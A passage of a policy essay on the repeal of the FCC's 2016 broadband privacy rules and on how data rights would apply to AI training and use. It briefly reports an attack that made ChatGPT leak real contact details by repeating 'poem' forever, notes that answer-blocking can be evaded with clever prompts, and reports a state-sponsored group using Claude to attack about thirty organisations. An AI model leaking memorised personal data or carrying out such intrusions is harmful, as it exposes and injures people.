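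Pai wanted the FTC to regulate broadband providers again. Wheeler, in *A goal realized*, objects that the FTC acts only after the harm is done and has no authority to make rules. It does have some, but the procedure is so slow that the agency seldom uses it for privacy. Gigi Sohn, his former counsellor at the FCC, warned in *The FCC's plan to kill net neutrality will also kill internet privacy* that the FTC might be unable to regulate providers at all. A federal appeals court had ruled that a company was entirely exempt from FTC oversight if any part of its business was a common carrier, as the digital rights group EFF explained at the time. AT&T had won that ruling while defending itself against an FTC lawsuit, and it was now lobbying for the FTC to take over. Sohn's fear was reasonable in April 2017, but it did not come true, because the full court reversed the ruling in February 2018.

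A common standard could have been strict. In May 2017 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had led the repeal in the House, introduced the BROWSER Act, which would have required both providers and platforms to get opt-in consent. Trade groups warned that it would put free websites behind paywalls, and no Democrat supported it, according to InsideSources. The bill died in committee. Equal treatment was a good reason to pass a general law, but Congress repealed the one strict rule without replacing it with a common standard.

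### How Congress cancelled them

Republicans repealed the rules using the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each house, with no filibuster in the Senate. By then the FCC, under Pai, had already paused the rules, and the opt-in requirement never took effect, as Winston & Strawn's *FCC Broadband Privacy Rules Nullified* (2017) notes. The Senate voted for repeal by 50 to 48 on March 23, 2017, and the House by 215 to 205 on March 28, according to National Journal's *S.J.RES 34 Passes Congress* (2017). No Democrat in either house voted for repeal, and fifteen House Republicans voted against it. President Trump signed the resolution on April 3.

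Wheeler says that Facebook and Google, which the rules did not cover, lobbied for the repeal along with the providers. The FCC's order gives his claim some support, since it records Google's argument that the law had not traditionally treated web browsing as sensitive. Google had an obvious interest in making this argument because a principle applied to Comcast in 2016 could later have been applied to Google.

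The Congressional Review Act also bars an agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" as the cancelled one, unless a later law authorises it. Wheeler wrote that the FCC could never again establish similar protections. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit read the bar more narrowly. The FCC had updated its data breach rules for telephone companies, and industry groups argued that the bar applied because the 2016 order had also contained breach rules. The court compared the new rule with the whole 2016 order, found them very different, and upheld the new rule by two votes to one. At least in that circuit, an agency can therefore reissue one part of a cancelled rule, but the ruling does not settle how many parts it could reissue.

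### The record since 2017

The FCC undid Wheeler's reclassification of broadband in December 2017 and restored it in 2024 under President Biden. Critics said the second reclassification would leave a gap, because it would shut out the FTC while the 2017 repeal of the privacy rules still limited the FCC. AEI's *Eliminating broadband privacy rules with one weird trick* makes this argument. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck the reclassification down. The Supreme Court had told judges the year before to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the court interpreted the law itself and ruled that broadband is an information service. Section 222 therefore protects the call to the car dealer but not the visit to its website. To protect their browsing data, customers depend on the FTC, their provider's own promises and state law, including a 2019 Maine statute that requires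 providers to get opt-in consent.

In October 2021, FTC staff published a study of how six internet providers, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, used customer data, based on answers the agency had ordered the companies to give. Several combined browsing and app data with other personal information to target advertising, and some grouped customers by traits such as race and sexual orientation. Several promised not to sell personal data but let other companies use and profit from it, and put the details in the fine print. The staff concluded that many providers could be at least as intrusive as the large advertising platforms.

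The study weakens Pai and Ohlhausen's reassurance, which was accurate about sales of individual histories but did not cover most of the business. The study doesn't show that the repeal caused these practices. Some of them predate the rules, and because the opt-in requirement never took effect, no one can compare how providers behaved with and without it.

Section 222 already required mobile carriers to have customers' consent before disclosing their locations. The carriers largely left companies further down the chain to obtain that consent. They gave the location data to aggregators, which sold it to other companies. In 2018 journalists reported abuses, including a Missouri sheriff's tracking of people's phones without a court order. In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's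 *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

The carriers paid and then sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and two others ruled for the FCC. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one because the agency's fines are not binding. A company does not have to pay until the Justice Department has sued and won, with a jury if the company wants one. The four carriers got no refund from the Court, but the next company to receive such a fine has less reason to pay it. The opt-in rule let the FCC punish the carriers six years after the abuses came to light, but it had not stopped the data from being sold.

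### The limits of the precedent for AI

The 2016 rules would have done little about the data practices that Wheeler later blamed for the dangers of AI. They covered only the internet connection that a provider sold, not search engines, social networks or even the provider's own email service. AI developers drew much of their training data from websites and platforms outside the rules. Google and Facebook would have held the same data if the rules had survived, so the repeal is poor evidence that Congress gave up a chance to restrain them.

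The episode is better evidence for Wheeler's view that Congress should write new law and create a new agency to apply it. The FCC was relying on a 1996 telephone statute, and the legal status of broadband changed four times between 2015 and 2025. But Congress could cancel a new agency's AI rules under the Congressional Review Act as quickly as it cancelled the FCC's, and if it modelled the agency's fines on the FCC's, a company could refuse to pay until the government won in court.

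One provision of the 2016 rules, which required opt-in consent for new uses of old data, bears directly on AI. A provider that wanted to train an AI model for outside clients on years of stored customer records would have had to ask each customer first if its earlier privacy policy had not covered that use.

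## What data rights would change in AI training and use

Wheeler told his interviewer on the CAFE podcast in November 2023 that "we are in those databases whether or not we want," because both of them had put things on the internet. He complained that their personal information and writing had become another company's asset, beyond their control. Copyright helps with only part of this, because it protects the wording of a post but not the facts in it, such as where the writer lives or what illness she has.

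### How one person's data reaches AI

Much of the text a language model learns from comes from scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. A company that runs a platform can also train its model on what users post there. People also type personal details into chatbots, often with more context than they would put into a search box. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, can read the email, calendar and files in any account the user connects, including what other people wrote.

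Suppose a woman named Dana has posted publicly for ten years about her town, her job and her migraines. She also asks a chatbot about her medication and her brother's divorce. Several companies have probably trained models on her posts, and the chatbot company holds information about her brother, who may never have used its product. The rules Wheeler favours would affect her differently when companies train models on her posts and when she uses the chatbot.

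| Rule | Collection | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The chatbot company can ask Dana before it stores her chats for other purposes; a scraper has no practical way to ask | Her chats stay out unless she agrees | An agent opens her email only with her permission |
| Data minimisation | The company keeps only what it needs to run the chatbot | The developer filters out names, phone numbers and health details | An agent booking a flight reads her calendar but not her whole inbox |
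| Correction or deletion | She can delete her posts and chats, but not copies that others have made | This works before training and mostly fails afterwards | She can correct what the chatbot remembers about her, or have the company block answers about her |
| Portability | She can take her posts and chats elsewhere | A rival can train on them if she agrees | She can move a chatbot's memory of her to another service |

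### Chats and company defaults

The rules work best on Dana's chats, because the company deals with her directly and can ask for her consent. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 policies and related documents from six of the largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, without first asking for consent, and four appeared to include children's chats. Amazon and Meta described no clear way to opt out. Most of the documents date from May 2025, and companies change them often.

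Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on users' chats only with their explicit consent. It now trains on them unless the user opts out, and it keeps chats for five years, or thirty days for users who opt out. Anthropic built a successful chatbot under the opt-in rule, so opt-in is clearly workable, though the switch suggests the company thought the extra data was worth having. Most developers still apply an opt-in rule to business customers. OpenAI, for example, does not train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in.

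Minimisation is harder to apply to a conversation than to a form. Only Microsoft told users that it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Even without those details, a chat that mentions Dana's small town, her job and her migraines could identify her to a neighbour. King and colleagues add that context can reveal more than the fact itself, as when someone explains how they caught a disease.

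### Public posts

Consent is unworkable for scraped text because a developer that copies billions of pages has no relationship with most of the people who wrote them or are described in them. A strict opt-in rule would therefore effectively ban scraping personal data. American law is much more permissive. Even California's privacy law, the broadest of any state's, excludes most information that people have made public, so it would do little for Dana's ten years of posts.

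The GDPR covers public posts, but regulators have let companies train on them without consent. Meta paused its plans to do so in June 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. That December, the EU's data protection authorities advised that developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. Meta began training on adults' public posts in May 2025 and offered a form to object, and a Cologne appeals court refused to stop the training. If Dana lived in Germany, she could have kept her posts out of Meta's training by submitting the form in time, but it would not have bound any other company that had copied them.

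The EU may soon write this approach into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a clause on AI training in November 2025. Member states opposed it in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but accepted a version in their October 21 negotiating position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that developers could rely on legitimate interest both to build AI and to run it. Many already do so, but the legal basis has been disputed. Sensitive data, such as health records, would be allowed in training data only if it got there incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

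Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls this a "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* and says companies' interests would automatically prevail. KIberblick reads the text differently, because legitimate interest already includes a duty to weigh the company's interest against the person's. That reading seems more accurate, but noyb is right that the added safeguards are thin. Member states rely on the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which a company can sometimes override. According to the industry group EAIF (2026), the Commission's original clause included a right to object that a company could not override and a duty of data minimisation.

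White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. But they would let a company treat coded records as non-personal if it could not identify the people described in them. A developer that bought such records for training might then have no duties to Dana under the GDPR. Wheeler's doubts about anonymity apply to these records.

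None of this is law yet. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

### Taking one person out of a trained model

Wheeler's word "databases" fits the collections of text that developers train on, but a trained model has no entry for Dana that someone could delete. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of parameters so that the model predicts the next word a little better. Each of Dana's posts changes many parameters slightly, and each parameter reflects text from many people. A model can still memorise some passages. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce real contact details by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

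The surest way to remove Dana's data from a model is to retrain the model without it, which can cost many millions of dollars. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text, but it is hard to prove that they remove every trace of that text. Companies can also block a model's answers about someone. When noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's birth date wrong, it reported that OpenAI had offered to block information about him but could not correct the date alone.

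Blocking is an incomplete form of deletion, and someone may get around it with a clever prompt. It may still give Dana most of what she wants, because much of the harm comes from other people seeing what the model outputs about her. The member states' rule on sensitive data allows the same compromise.

US regulators have a harsher remedy. King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC ordered to delete both the personal data they had used to train AI and the resulting algorithms. In a 2021 settlement, for instance, the FTC made Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, destroy face recognition models built from customers' pictures. The agency said Everalbum had misled customers about when it used face recognition. Such an order takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, which deleting the data alone would not do.

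By 2025 the FTC had not ordered any large developer of language models to destroy a model. Destroying a general model over one person's complaint would be drastic, since millions of users would lose it too. The FTC must first show that the company broke the law, and scraping public posts often breaks no American privacy law.

### Whether privacy law is enough

Amba Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks privacy law can handle much of AI oversight. She and Myers West argued that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation" in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, which Kak presented to a House subcommittee in October 2023. Italy used its privacy law to block ChatGPT in spring 2023 and lifted the ban after OpenAI made changes, including a setting that lets users keep their chats out of training. Clearview AI claimed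 to have captured more than 10 billion faceprints from online photos. A settlement under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting faceprints now bars the company from offering its database to most private businesses. Gig workers in Amsterdam used the GDPR's right of access to challenge automated firing.

Kak's main proposal is a data minimisation rule that would apply whether or not the user has consented. It would also limit companies' freedom to train AI on data they had collected for another purpose. Dana's social network could not train AI on ten years of her posts just because she had once accepted its terms.

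Kak's examples are most persuasive for AI systems that cannot work without the protected data, such as face recognition, which needs faceprints. A language model does not need Dana's posts in particular, so a rule that kept them out of its training data would protect her but hardly change what the model could do.

King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, doubt that even the GDPR is enough. Privacy laws generally let companies collect data and then expect people to exercise their rights with hundreds of companies individually. Kak presented the ADPPA, the failed federal bill of 2022, as a strong baseline, but King and Meinhardt object that it would have left most collection opt-out. They want opt-in to become the norm. They also want developers to disclose where their training data comes from, which would at least tell people whom to contact.

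They recognise that people tire of consent requests, as Europe's cookie banners have shown. They prefer the approach of Apple's iPhone software, which asks once per app whether the app may track the user elsewhere. By one estimate they cite, about 70 percent of users declined. If people responded to AI training the same way, developers would lose most consumer chats as training data. That would hurt developers, but it would also show that a user's failure to opt out is poor evidence of consent.

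Opt-in rules do little to limit inferences drawn from other people's data. King and Meinhardt point out that AI can affect people whose data no developer used for training. A model trained on data from thousands of other migraine sufferers might guess Dana's condition from an ordinary account of her week. Researchers at ETH Zurich found in 2023 that language models could infer traits such as location and income from Reddit comments with up to 85 percent accuracy.

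Dana could refuse every request for training data and still be exposed in this way. She would need a rule on how companies use data, such as one forbidding an insurer to act on the guess. A privacy law could include such a rule if it counted inferences as personal data. Kak supports some limits like this, including bans on software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Her argument is stronger here, because a privacy law can regulate what companies do with data as well as how they collect it.

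### Whether the biggest data hoards win

Wheeler also wants data rules because he thinks data brings market power. In his June 2023 article for Brookings, he wrote that "those with the biggest data hoards have an advantage" in AI. The parameter count he cited for GPT-4 does not support this, because a model with fewer parameters may have been trained on more text.

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared two of its models, Gopher and Chinchilla. It had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion word fragments, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla did better on most tests. This supports Wheeler's view that more data helps, but the training data was mainly web pages, books, news and code, not private records from a platform.

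Kak made a more careful version of the argument before a Senate committee in 2024. Kak and Myers West conceded that data in general is plentiful, but said that good data is scarce, especially in fields such as medicine and finance. A company with good data can train a smaller model that beats a larger one. They thought this would favour the big platforms.

The ranking of models in late 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies with the most personal data build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic began without a platform's user data, and King and Meinhardt note that the two companies had to look elsewhere for training material. Yet in November their newest models led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Meta has the posts of billions of people but is not among the leaders. Google is, which gives Wheeler some support, but it also designs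 its own chips and has some of the field's best researchers, so no one can tell from its position how much its users' data contributed.

Recent progress also seems to depend less on personal data than Wheeler expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This training needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs personal data such as Dana's holiday photos.

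In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account fits Wheeler's later concern with computing power better than his earlier concern with data.

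Data may matter more once a company has a good model. ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025, so OpenAI now has plenty of user data, but it gained most of those users after it had taken the lead. Wheeler's theory may fit personal assistants better than the underlying models. Google's assistant can draw on years of a customer's email, while a newcomer starts with nothing. Portability would help the newcomer, because Dana could bring her chat history and her old assistant's memory with her. That data would include details of her brother's divorce, which would be transferred whether or not he agreed.

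### What the GDPR did to competition

Data rules can strengthen large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers for purposes such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers.

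Another group of economists, led by Rebecca Janssen, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps arriving fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have depended on data that users would rather not have given, so losing them had some benefit. But the fall in new apps suggests that data rules can hurt the newcomers Wheeler wants them to help.

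Neither study is about AI models, though a large developer can similarly spread the cost of lawyers and consent systems over more customers. Looser rules could favour large companies too. noyb argues that the member states' clause would mainly benefit companies that already hold the most data, because most European companies have less data and capital. Both effects are plausible. Kak's limit on reuse is promising because it would constrain a company with ten services and a billion users far more than a start-up with one product.

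### Harms that data rules do not reach

A model can learn to break into computers without anyone's personal data, by training on public code and security manuals and practising on test systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had done most of the work. A consent rule for Dana's posts and chats would not have prevented those attacks, and it would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon or an agent from ignoring its instructions. Data minimisation could still limit the damage from a break-in, because no one can steal information that a company never collected, as Kak and Myers West observe.
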